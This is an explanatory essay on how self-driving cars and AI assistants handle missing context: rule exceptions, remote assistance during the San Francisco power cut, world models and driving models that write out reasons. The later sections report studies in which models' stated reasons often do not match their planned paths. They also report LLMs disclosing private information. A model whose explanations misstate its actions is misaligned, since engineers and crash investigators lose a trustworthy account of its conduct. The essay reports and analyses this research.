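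Traffic laws are difficult to write down for a car because they have exceptions. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line, but a driver may cross one when something blocks the lane. A car that treats the rule as absolute will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe, describes a simulated car that learned through reinforcement learning to use this exception.

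The car proposed a path, and the training software scored it against three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. Leaving out a scaling factor for each rule, the score was:

$$r = \rho_1 f_{\text{collision}} + \rho_1 \rho_2 \,(f_{\text{lane}} + f_{\text{road}})$$

- Each $f$ is −1 if the path breaks that rule at any point, and 0 otherwise.
- $\rho_1$ is the weight of the most important rule and is always 1.
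- $\rho_2$ is 1 in normal driving and drops to 0.1 when the car approaches an obstacle.

Near an obstacle, the penalty for leaving the lane was therefore a tenth of its usual size, while the penalty for a collision stayed the same. The car also earned rewards for reaching the end of the route and for being back in its own lane when it got there.

Bogdoll tested this on simulated roads with an object blocking the lane. Neither of two learning programs coped when it controlled the steering and acceleration directly, and changing the rule weights made no clear difference. The more capable program drove much better when it planned whole paths, and changing the weights then improved its driving further. Most of the remaining failures came from moving back into the lane too early.

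In the experiment, the simulator supplied the obstacle's position, and approaching any obstacle was enough to relax the rules, so the experiment did not test the step where misreadings occur. On a real road, the vehicle ahead may be a broken-down van, the last car in a queue at a red light or a school bus, and only the van justifies crossing the line. Waymo's school-bus recall involved a similar mistake, in which the vehicles applied a sensible exception in the wrong situation.

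Bogdoll's design also uses its rules only during training, so a change in the law would require retraining the car. Bogdoll contrasts this with a system by Patrikar and colleagues that applies rules while driving. A classifier estimates whether the scene resembles the training data, and a rule-based planner takes over if it doesn't. Engineers can edit those rules directly. However, the rule-based planner takes over only if the classifier recognises the scene as unfamiliar, and a closed lane can look much like any other empty lane.

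### Rain, tunnels and roadworks

Sometimes the missing fact is a general condition, such as a slippery road. Bogdoll describes an experiment by Grundt and colleagues in which a simulated car received only its own speed and the distance to a stationary obstacle. It was supposed to stop 2 to 15 metres short of the obstacle, but it failed when the road was slippery. At the same speed and distance, the car needed to brake earlier on a wet road than on a dry one, but it had no information about which road it was on. Training it on rainy scenes and giving it the road's friction as a third input solved the problem.

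A real car has to estimate such conditions. *ContextVLM*, an early attempt by Sural, Naren and Rajkumar, lists 24 of them, including rain, fog, tunnels, heavy traffic and construction zones. Their system gives a vision-language model a camera image and asks a yes-or-no question about each condition. The answers could change how the car uses its equipment. In a tunnel, for example, the car can't receive satellite signals, so it has to track its position from lane markings and motion sensors. It needs an accurate position to make good use of its map.

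The system answered over 95 per cent of the questions correctly, taking about a hundredth of a second for each. At exactly 95 per cent accuracy with independent errors, it would answer all 24 questions correctly for only 29 per cent of images, though errors probably cluster in difficult images. Accuracy also overstates performance on rare conditions, because a system that always answered "no" to the tunnel question would nearly always be right.

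The labels are also open to doubt. People labelled 1,467 of the images by hand, and vision-language models labelled the other 66,647. Sural and colleagues kept a machine label only if every model was more than 90 per cent confident, and they checked a large sample. But this procedure discards the uncertain cases, where a car most needs help.

Even a correct answer may not be specific enough. For example, it may identify a construction zone but not which lane is closed.

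### Alerts from people on the spot

If a road crew digitally shares which lane it has closed, or a fire engine's crew shares where it is going, a car can receive that information before the cones or flashing lights come into view.

San Francisco's dispatchers already send "avoid the area" messages to robotaxi companies. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. on 20 December 2025, during a large power cut, they sent two about a fire near Grant Avenue. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a Waymo car then blocked a fire crew heading to the fire. A dispatcher who phoned Waymo to have the car moved was still on hold at 5:53.

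The city's account doesn't show whether the car entered the area after the messages or was already there. If it was already there, a way out would have been more useful than a warning to stay away. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that two city departments recommended connecting the messages to Waymo's software, and that at a hearing in March a company representative could not commit to doing so.

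In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that online tracking apps show where school buses are, so Waymo could have routed its cars around them, though as far as he knows it did not. A bus's position doesn't show whether children are getting on, but a car could use it to be more cautious about any large vehicle with flashing lights nearby.

A lane with no reported closure may still be closed, because the crew may not have reported it or may have started early. Waymo changed its operations in June 2026 to identify planned freeway closures better, but its cars still entered closed lanes that autumn. False alerts are also a risk, because a forged one could divert a whole fleet. A digital signature can prove who sent an alert, but it can't prove that the alert is correct.

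### Driving in fewer places

If software can't interpret a kind of situation reliably, its maker can narrow the operational design domain to avoid it, even before anyone understands the fault. Waymo did this after its cars drove into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

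Before the pause, Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Passengers there now have to travel on ordinary streets, which usually takes longer and brings the cars closer to pedestrians, cyclists and cross traffic. American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so the restriction may move some of the danger to ordinary streets rather than remove it. Waymo still collects freeway experience through tests with specialists behind the wheel.

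A company can also limit the hours its cars drive. Koopman reports that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to stop driving while school buses were operating. Stopping would have kept its cars from passing loading buses at those times, but also taken them off the road during some of the busiest hours of the day.

Restrictions work best when the company can predict the problem. During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, but reports to San Francisco of trouble with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm. The cars were already on the streets, and many were waiting for help.

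### When to ask

Asking a person is worthwhile if the expected loss from acting on the best guess is greater than the cost of asking plus the expected loss that remains after an answer, which may be wrong:

$$L_{\text{guess}} > c + L_{\text{answer}}$$

Here, $c$ includes the delay and the trouble to the person who has to answer. The same condition applies to a car contacting remote assistance and to a chatbot asking its user to clarify a message.

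The table shows the expected loss in the flashing red lights example if the person who answers is right only 95 per cent of the time. The penalties are still 1000 for wrongly moving and 100 for wrongly staying, and the loss from asking is not yet included.

| Time | Chance of a bus | Never asks | Asks and weighs the answer | Asks and always obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School morning | 90% | 10 | 10 | 45.5 |
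| Late at night | 2% | 20 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

At night, asking is worth up to 14.1. In the morning it is worth nothing, because the car should stay where it is even if the answer is "not a bus", which still leaves a 32 per cent chance of a bus. A car that acts on every answer does more than four times as badly in the morning as one that never asks. Asking can therefore increase the danger if the software gives the answer too much weight.

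### The people who answer

For remote assistance to work, according to Koopman (2026) in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, the car must recognise that it needs help, reduce the immediate danger and make contact. A skilled person must then be available, understand the scene, and have the authority to act or know someone who does. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars didn't recognise the signs for a closed freeway ramp, so nothing prompted them to ask about the signs. In Austin, the car asked for help but received a wrong answer.

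*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of these workers. It is based on letters to seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Without that number, or the share of answers that are wrong, outsiders can't tell whether a company's cars request help too often or too rarely.

All seven also claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office points out that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The software can easily reject bad advice that conflicts with something it has detected with high confidence, such as a wall in the way. But cars usually request advice because the software's confidence is low, and then it may have little basis for overruling the answer.

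Markey's office is also concerned about where the remote assistants work. Half of Waymo's assistants are overseas, and the company requires them to have a local driving licence rather than an American one. A foreign driving test might not cover American school-bus law, for example. But the wrong answer in the Austin case came from an assistant in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain it.

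Messages take 250 milliseconds to travel one way between Waymo's cars and its overseas assistants, and 150 within the United States. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no, since a person needs much longer to understand the scene. Delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no comparable limit for remote assistance.

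Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, while accepting that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. That seems fair, because the Austin error is one case and the companies have not released figures showing how many errors the operators prevent.

### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car asked remote assistance to confirm that it could go, and waited for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new.

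The cars managed well for the first few hours. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume, and the waits grew longer. In a January filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

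Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide two months later. If it had the same number that evening, and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have handled 140 requests a minute. Suppose that each of the 829 cars reached a dark light once a minute and asked at one in six of them. Those cars alone would have needed almost all the assistants, leaving hardly anyone for the rest of the fleet. (The 30 seconds and the two rates are invented.)

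The delay from asking for confirmation therefore depends on how many other cars are asking. On an ordinary day it lasts a few seconds, and asking is a worthwhile precaution. During a power cut, the same request can leave a car standing in a junction, and at some point treating the light as a four-way stop becomes safer. Waymo's cars kept waiting, which Koopman told Fortune (2025) looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is not so clear, because the rule that made the cars wait was part of their design.

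The city's records show how the waiting affected other people. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of one 53-minute call on hold. SFMTA says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but also that busy staff probably failed to record many incidents.

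Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies the internet, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there no longer need to send a query about each dark traffic light. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, describing this as communicating with the whole fleet. A single message can replace thousands of answers because all the cars lacked the same fact. A traffic light that looks dark in a camera image might be a lit one that the software has failed to detect, but that is much less likely if the whole district has no power.

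The new message could also make a car too confident. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions that day. The car still has to detect the officer there, because treating the junction as a four-way stop would be wrong.

### Questions from assistants

Deciding whether to stop and ask is usually easier for an AI assistant than for a self-driving car. The user is often present and knows what they want, and pausing to ask doesn't block an ambulance, as a stopped car can. If a user tells an agent to delete the old drafts in a shared folder, asking which ones they mean takes a few seconds, while a wrong guess could destroy a colleague's work.

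Asking questions helps considerably when information is missing. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from real programming tasks and let agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. Asking questions improved performance by up to 74 per cent compared with working from the incomplete instructions alone. However, the models had difficulty distinguishing incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they could not reliably tell when to ask.

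AI assistants may also ask the wrong question. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school arithmetic but scored 40 to 50 per cent on logic and planning. Models often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete problem, so improving a model's problem-solving won't necessarily make it better at noticing what is missing.

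Evidence from real use is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, the company's coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This shows that the agent asked more when tasks were harder, but not whether it asked the right questions.

People also get tired of answering questions. According to the same Anthropic research, new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been supervising it differently rather than less. But an agent that asks permission for every harmless step gives its user a reason to turn off all the questions, including the one about the colleague's draft.

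The user may not know the answer either. They may confirm that the drafts can be deleted without knowing that a colleague still works from one of them. The agent would do better to check when each file was last opened, or to ask the colleague. It could also move the drafts to a recoverable folder, which is acceptable whether or not anyone still needs them, so the question matters much less.

### Sensors and memory for assistants

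An assistant can avoid asking some questions by observing the user's circumstances. *ContextAgent* (2025), by Yang, Xu and colleagues, describes an assistant that receives video and sound from wearable devices. It summarises what is happening around the user, combines the summary with a profile drawn from the user's past, and estimates whether the user needs help. If so, it chooses tools such as a calendar or a map. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases from nine areas of daily life, it was up to 8.5 per cent more accurate than the alternatives at predicting when to help, and up to 6 per cent more accurate at choosing tools.

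These gains are modest given that they require a constant stream of video and sound. A successor from the same group, *ProAgent* (2025), runs on augmented-reality glasses connected to a nearby computer. It keeps its less demanding sensors running and uses the more demanding ones only when they seem likely to matter. Its predictions were up to 33.4 per cent more accurate than those of earlier systems. Recording less also exposes less of the user's life, but the system must then detect important moments using only the less demanding sensors.

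Collecting context can also reduce the privacy of people near the user. A user can agree to wear a camera, but the friend across the table may not know that it is recording. An assistant that has collected private facts may also reveal them to the wrong person. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 disclosed private information in 39 per cent of the situations where people would not, and ChatGPT in 57 per cent. Those models are old, but deciding what to share is still difficult, because a medical fact that belongs in a message to a doctor may not belong in one to an employer.

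Often a single fact would be enough. For the driver who asked about the car wash in the rain, the assistant needed only a rain sensor reading and didn't have to record anyone. The user who has lost a job and asks about tall bridges is a much harder case. Evidence of their state of mind might be in their messages, their voice or their movements over the past week, and collecting it would mean watching many people who are in no danger.

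## World models and models that reason about the scene

A car or an assistant can learn about the present from maps, messages and sensors, but to act well it must also estimate what will happen next. A child who has walked behind a van may come out on the other side, and a deleted file may be impossible to recover. World models are trained to predict such changes.

### How a latent world model works

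A latent world model predicts a short list of numbers that summarises the scene, called the hidden or latent state, instead of every pixel of the next camera image. Predicting every pixel would waste most of the effort on details such as leaves and reflections. The simulated car built by Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its learned summary of the past, uses a common five-step design.

1. **Encode.** A network turns the current observation, $o_t$, into a list of numbers: $e_t = \text{encode}(o_t)$. The observation is a front-camera image plus measurements such as speed and steering angle.
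2. **Update the memory.** The new memory depends on the old memory, the last estimate of the scene and the last action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
3. **Predict.** From memory alone, the model guesses what the scene should now be like: $\hat{z}_t \sim p(z \mid h_t)$. The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", so one memory can lead to several different guesses.
4. **Correct.** The model makes a second estimate that also uses the new observation: $z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, e_t)$.
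5. **Imagine.** The model repeats steps 2 and 3 with possible future actions and no new observations, and predicts a reward, $\hat{r}$, at each step.

Training reduces the gap between the guess in step 3 and the corrected estimate in step 4, so the model gradually learns to predict. It can then score an imagined future of H steps by adding up the predicted rewards:

$$J = \hat{r}_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat{r}_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\,\hat{r}_{t+H}$$

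The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for a little less. Li and colleagues simulate 15 steps ahead and add an estimate of the rewards after that.

Suppose a car is passing parked vehicles at 17 mph when a child on the pavement walks behind a van. In the next frame the child is out of sight, so $e_t$ describes only a van. But $h_t$ can still carry the child over from earlier frames, and in some of the futures drawn from it the child steps into the road. The model imagines three actions: keeping the same speed, slowing to 12 mph and stopping. If the child does step out, assume that the car always hits them at 17 mph, hits them one time in ten at 12 mph, and never hits them if it has stopped. A collision carries a penalty of 1000, slowing a penalty of 1 and stopping a penalty of 20. (All these figures are invented.)

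| Action | Expected penalty if the memory keeps the child (10% chance of stepping out) | Expected penalty if the memory loses the child (0.05% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to 17 mph | 100 | 0.5 |
| Slow to 12 mph | 11 | 1.05 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 |

The car should slow down if the child is in memory and carry on otherwise, even though the current image is the same in both columns. The hidden state serves the same purpose as the belief state described earlier, except that the model learns from data how to update it.

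The information kept in the hidden state depends on the training. Li and colleagues point out that lane edges and nearby vehicles fill only a small part of the image, so a model trained to reproduce pixels may ignore them. They therefore also trained their model to output the car's position in the lane and the positions and speeds of up to three nearby vehicles. A school bus's stop arm fills even fewer pixels, and neither of the added outputs covers it. If the hidden state omits the stop arm, it represents a loading bus and a parked one the same way, and predictions made from that state can't distinguish them.

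### Simulators and training aids

Companies use the term "world model" for at least three things: a simulator that generates scenes, an aid for training driving software, and a model that runs in the car.

Waymo (2026) announced a simulator called the Waymo World Model in February. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, keeps them consistent for minutes. Waymo's version produces laser data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it by choosing the car's actions, rearranging the road and its users, or describing the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words.

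This lets engineers replay a real drive with a different decision. If a car gave way, they can generate what might have happened if it had gone first. Older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recordings, fail when the new route strays too far from the original, because it needs views the cameras never recorded. The learned model fills these gaps with realistic detail. But if a van blocked the view, the recording doesn't show whether a child was behind it, so the simulator can only supply a plausible answer.

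Waymo's published examples of simulated scenes include a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About two months later, a flood swept one of its cars into a creek in San Antonio. Waymo has not disclosed whether it had tested the car's software on flood scenes, and still water in a cul-de-sac is different from a current across a 40 mph road. Simulating a flood doesn't ensure that the car will learn to stop for one. The simulator must also model the current's effect correctly, or somebody must mark driving into the water as a failure.

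Lou Tiancheng, chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, makes a similar point in an article for KrASIA. Lou writes that a useful world model needs a good objective, accurate motion and realistic reactions from other road users, and that a photorealistic model can still lack any of them. Reactions are especially hard to learn from recordings of human drivers, because people may behave differently around a car that doesn't drive like a person. A car trained with the wrong reactions learns to drive in a simulated world that Lou calls "an incomplete fiction".

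During training, a world model lets driving software practise in imagined scenes instead of in a simulator or on a road. Li and colleagues compared a car trained this way with one trained by PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that has no world model. Their car scored nearly 200 after 80,000 interactions with a driving simulator, while the PPO car was still below 150 after 300,000. The test used light to moderate traffic on straight and curved roads, and the PPO car had default settings, so the result shows faster learning rather than safe driving. Once trained, a car like theirs still uses the encoder and the memory, but it chooses each action without comparing imagined futures.

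### Imagining futures while driving

Other systems predict possible futures while driving. Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and some driving models do the same before they plan a path. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, replaced the written steps with predictions. Their system, LCDrive, proposes one second of driving, predicts where nearby road users will then be relative to the car, and repeats these two steps until it has covered five seconds of driving. It does this for two alternatives before planning the next 6.4 seconds.

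Tan and colleagues tested LCDrive on 53 hours of recorded driving against a version without reasoning and a similar model that reasons in English.

| Reasoning | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collisions within 5 seconds | Leaves the road within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 m | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| English | 1.65 m | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Predictions only (before reinforcement learning) | 1.67 m | 1.6% | 3.5% |
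| Predictions only (after reinforcement learning) | 1.63 m | 0.8% | 3.3% |

Both kinds of reasoning helped. LCDrive roughly matched the English-language model after training on less than a hundredth as much driving data, so predictions seem to be an efficient way to reason.

In Tan and colleagues' results, the English-language model was closer to the human path than LCDrive in nine of the 15 types of scene, including scenes with pedestrians and cyclists and those that required obeying traffic controls. This contradicts their statement that LCDrive had a lower error in every type. LCDrive had a lower overall error largely because it did better in general driving, which made up 30 per cent of the test.

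The result for traffic controls may arise because LCDrive's predictions describe only the positions and movements of other road users. They leave out traffic lights, although the lights do appear in LCDrive's camera images. The English-language model's larger training set is another possible reason.

LCDrive also learns little about how other road users react to the car. To make its training examples, Tan and colleagues took the recorded movements of other road users and recalculated them relative to where the proposed action would have put the car. If the proposed action is to pull out in front of a driver, that driver still moves exactly as in the recording. LCDrive therefore learns how the scene would look from the new position, but not whether the driver would brake.

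AgentWorld, the system in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, November 2026), also organises the scene around road users. It has a set of special tokens, units that a language model handles like words. Training ties each token in use to one nearby road user, so that the token represents the road user's type, position and motion. The model then writes a short reason referring to the relevant tokens, chooses a manoeuvre and plans a path.

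Many earlier systems generate pictures of the future, and Wang and colleagues argue that most of the detail in these pictures is irrelevant to planning. In an open-loop test without data on the car's own motion, AgentWorld's average error was 0.27 metres, compared with 0.30 and 0.53 for two systems that generate pictures. AgentWorld took 0.31 seconds per plan, while the other two took 0.40 and 0.36. At 40 mph a car covers about 5.5 metres in 0.31 seconds, so such a system still needs something faster for emergencies.

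The more convincing evidence is a test of whether the planner uses the tokens. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the tokens but kept each one matched to its road user, performance hardly changed. When they broke the match, the average error rose to 0.63 metres and the collision rate rose from 0.08 to 0.74 per cent. The driving models described earlier, by contrast, planned almost as well without their cameras. Giving AgentWorld data on the car's own motion reduced its error only from 0.27 to 0.25 metres, so it doesn't seem to depend much on copying that motion.

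In closed-loop simulation, AgentWorld succeeded in 61.4 per cent of test drives, compared with 57.7 per cent for AutoVLA, the best earlier system in the comparison. It is a world model only in a loose sense, because it learns in training to forecast a path for each road user but doesn't make a separate forecast for each action the car might take.

### Driving models that write out reasons

Nvidia announced its Alpamayo line of driving models in January 2026. In Alpamayo, a vision-language model receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a short reason for a decision, such as moving left because a stopped lorry is blocking the right side. A second network then turns random noise into a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this second network uses the first one's internal record of everything it has processed, including the images and recent motion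 as well as the written reason. The path can therefore depend directly on the images and bypass the reason.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training in stages that first improve the model's general understanding of road scenes, then add driving actions, and finally strengthen its reasoning and the agreement between its outputs. Nvidia released the latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026, according to the company's *LLM Info*. Nvidia says it combines a reasoning model of 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with a path-planning network of 2 billion. The earlier versions are less than a third of its size.

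Nvidia calls models of this kind "implicit world models operating in a semantic space". A sentence such as "the child may step out" is a prediction, but it doesn't specify where or when. In *Research on World Models Is Not Merely Injecting World Knowledge*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing the work between written reasoning, which is easier for people to check, and hidden states, which are better suited to continuous physical detail.

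Waymo uses a language model in a smaller role. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, laser and radar data, and a slower vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. In the article's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. The fast component registers free space, while the language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. As in the school-street problem, the fast component lacks context, in this case general knowledge about fires.

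Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) gives police hand signals as another use for such "hints". It also describes these models as too slow for real-time control and as having too little spatial awareness to drive on their own. Waymo has not published how often the hints are right or how often they change the car's path. Three months later, Waymo recalled its software over a fault at intersections where police direct traffic by hand, so the component had not made the cars reliable there.

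### Whether the reasons match the actions

A written reason would be useful to engineers, remote assistants and crash investigators if it were the real reason for the car's path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether it was in four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5.

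They first changed the meaning of what a model had written, for instance by replacing "left" with "right", and let it plan a path from the altered text. Any change in wording can disturb a path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared what remained with the effect of blanking out the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. In AutoVLA and ORION, the average was only about 3 per cent. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had an effect of about 16 per cent in these two models, so they depended more on having some text than on what it meant.

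Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went in the direction stated in its unaltered text. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both slightly less than half.

In the two tests, AutoVLA's reasons usually match its path but hardly influence it, while Alpamayo-1.5's reasons have some influence on its path but often don't match it. AutoVLA's pattern likely arises because it receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can determine both the text and the path. Agreement between them is therefore poor evidence that one produced the other. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may be less serious than they look, because the test judged the path by which side it ended on, and a small move to the right on a road that bends left can still end on the left.

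In another test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had given as the reason for its path, such as a stopped lorry. The models then stopped mentioning the object, so their stated reasons did depend on the images. But their new paths did not always match their new reasons.

In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and its path did not change at all. This is an extreme result from a single scene, so it can't establish a general rule, and the larger study did find some effect. Both results fit the finding described earlier that Alpamayo-1.5 often mentioned an obstacle and still planned a path into it. Nobody has yet published the same tests for Alpamayo 2 Super. Until someone does, an investigator who reads that a car slowed for a pedestrian should check the claim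 against the car's other records.

### Predicting clicks and users' goals

An assistant that acts on websites can also use a world model to predict what a click will do before making it. This is useful because some clicks, such as those that confirm a purchase or delete a file, can't be undone. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), Gu and colleagues had a language model describe in words what each possible click would probably do, then rate these predicted results and choose the best click. This raised an agent's success rate from about 18 to 24 per cent on a benchmark of tasks with realistic websites. An agent that tried out different routes on the sites themselves reached about 26 per cent, but that method is safe only on test sites.

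Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, found that general-purpose language models at the time often failed to predict the result of an action, and trained a separate model to do so. It predicts only the important differences between one page and the next, since most of a page stays the same after a click. Using these predictions to choose actions improved the agent without further training it. Both studies used models that are now two years old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

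For the agent told to delete the old drafts in a shared folder, such a model might predict that the files will disappear for everyone and that the folder has no recycle bin. That would be a good reason to pause, but it would not reveal which drafts the user meant. For this the agent needs a model of the user. One approach, called inverse planning, starts from the goals a person might have and asks how likely each would be to produce what the person has just done and said:

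$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, words}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{actions, words} \mid \text{goal})$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out the drafts, and is equally likely to mean their own drafts or everybody's. Just before giving the instruction, the user sorted the list by author. If people do this 60 per cent of the time when they mean their own drafts and 10 per cent when they mean everybody's (both figures are invented), the probability that the user means their own rises from 50 to 86 per cent. The agent can then delete the user's drafts, which both goals require, and ask about the rest.

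Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues tested a system of this kind in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). In one setting, a person and an assistant work together among locked doors, keys and gems, and the person gives instructions that are ambiguous on their own. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to use those words under each possible plan. The system inferred people's goals more accurately than GPT-4V, then a leading vision-language model, and its conclusions closely matched those of human raters. The researchers knew every goal a person could have in these settings, but a user of a shared folder may have a goal that nobody listed.

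### What prediction leaves out

A car with a perfect world model can still take the wrong action. None of the six vehicles that passed the loading school bus in Austin hit anyone. A perfect model would have correctly predicted that the Waymo car could pass the bus, hit nobody and arrive sooner, but passing the bus was still illegal and dangerous as a habit.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) states the objection in general terms, arguing that a world model can show what might happen but not what the system should do. It separates physical constraints from norms, the rules that permit, require or forbid an action. A concrete barrier stops a car whether or not its software has a rule about barriers, but a red light stops only drivers and systems that obey it. Any accurate forecast of where a car can go therefore reflects physical constraints, but it may not reflect norms.

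Li and colleagues rewarded their car for making progress and driving fast, and penalised it for straying from the centre of the lane, crashing or leaving the road. By that score, an imagined future in which the car passes a loading bus without a collision is better than one in which it waits. More accurate predictions would only make this ranking more certain, because the gap is in how the futures are scored.

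Norms affect what people do, so a model has to learn many of them to predict traffic well, such as that cars stop at red lights. However, it learns them as patterns of common behaviour rather than as rules. On a road where most drivers speed, an accurate model will predict speeding. In Austin, it would have learned from the vehicles that passed the bus that traffic sometimes flows past a loading bus.

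Engineers can instead write norms into the objective, with a large penalty for passing a loading bus. Lou agrees that the objective matters but argues that it can't be a "brittle checklist of handwritten rules", because driving also involves comfort and cooperation with other people. That argument supports adding to the checklist more than it supports doing without one. A ban on passing loading buses is easy to write down, even though no list will cover every courtesy at a narrow bridge.

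Hybrid systems keep some rules outside the learned model, as with the rule ontologies in the previous section. Sifakis favours this approach and distinguishes norms from values. Values determine how much weight the system gives each outcome, so they can justify breaking a norm, but the norm still applies. For example, a car that crosses a solid line to get round a broken-down van should return to its lane as soon as it can. A system that stores norms and values separately can keep track of a norm even while breaking it.

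Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, like Tesla, now uses a large end-to-end model, whose parts are trained together to turn sensor data into driving. But Waymo adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard. Axios notes that such a standard would also favour Waymo over its newer rivals.

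Waymo described the legal checks in August 2026, and that autumn its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. The company has not explained why the checks did not prevent this. One possible reason is that software can only enforce a closure it has recognised, so a hybrid still depends on reading the situation correctly. A hybrid works best when the condition that triggers a rule is easy to detect, as with a speed limit stored in a map.

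Large language models offer another way to supply norms, because their training text includes traffic laws, driving manuals and many arguments about manners. They may therefore have learned rules that no engineer wrote down. The burning vehicle in Waymo's example is a case where this could help. LCDrive's weaker results in scenes with traffic controls also fit the idea that reasoning in words helps with rules, but this is weak evidence because the training data differed.

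Training a model to drive can damage this knowledge. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from, using questions about what matters in a road scene. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent and its general-purpose counterpart 70.6 per cent. Some of that gap may come from formatting, because the test counted unparseable answers as wrong. Another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below its counterpart, so a large loss is avoidable. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference in losses mainly to what each model's training rewarded. The loss was smallest when training rewarded correct answers to questions separately from driving.

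Even if a model retains a norm through training, the studies of written reasons provide little evidence that the norm will affect the car's actions. The model could correctly write that the car must wait for the bus while the path network plans a path past the bus. Checking the path against the written reason would catch some of these cases, and would be easier than judging from scratch whether the path is legal.

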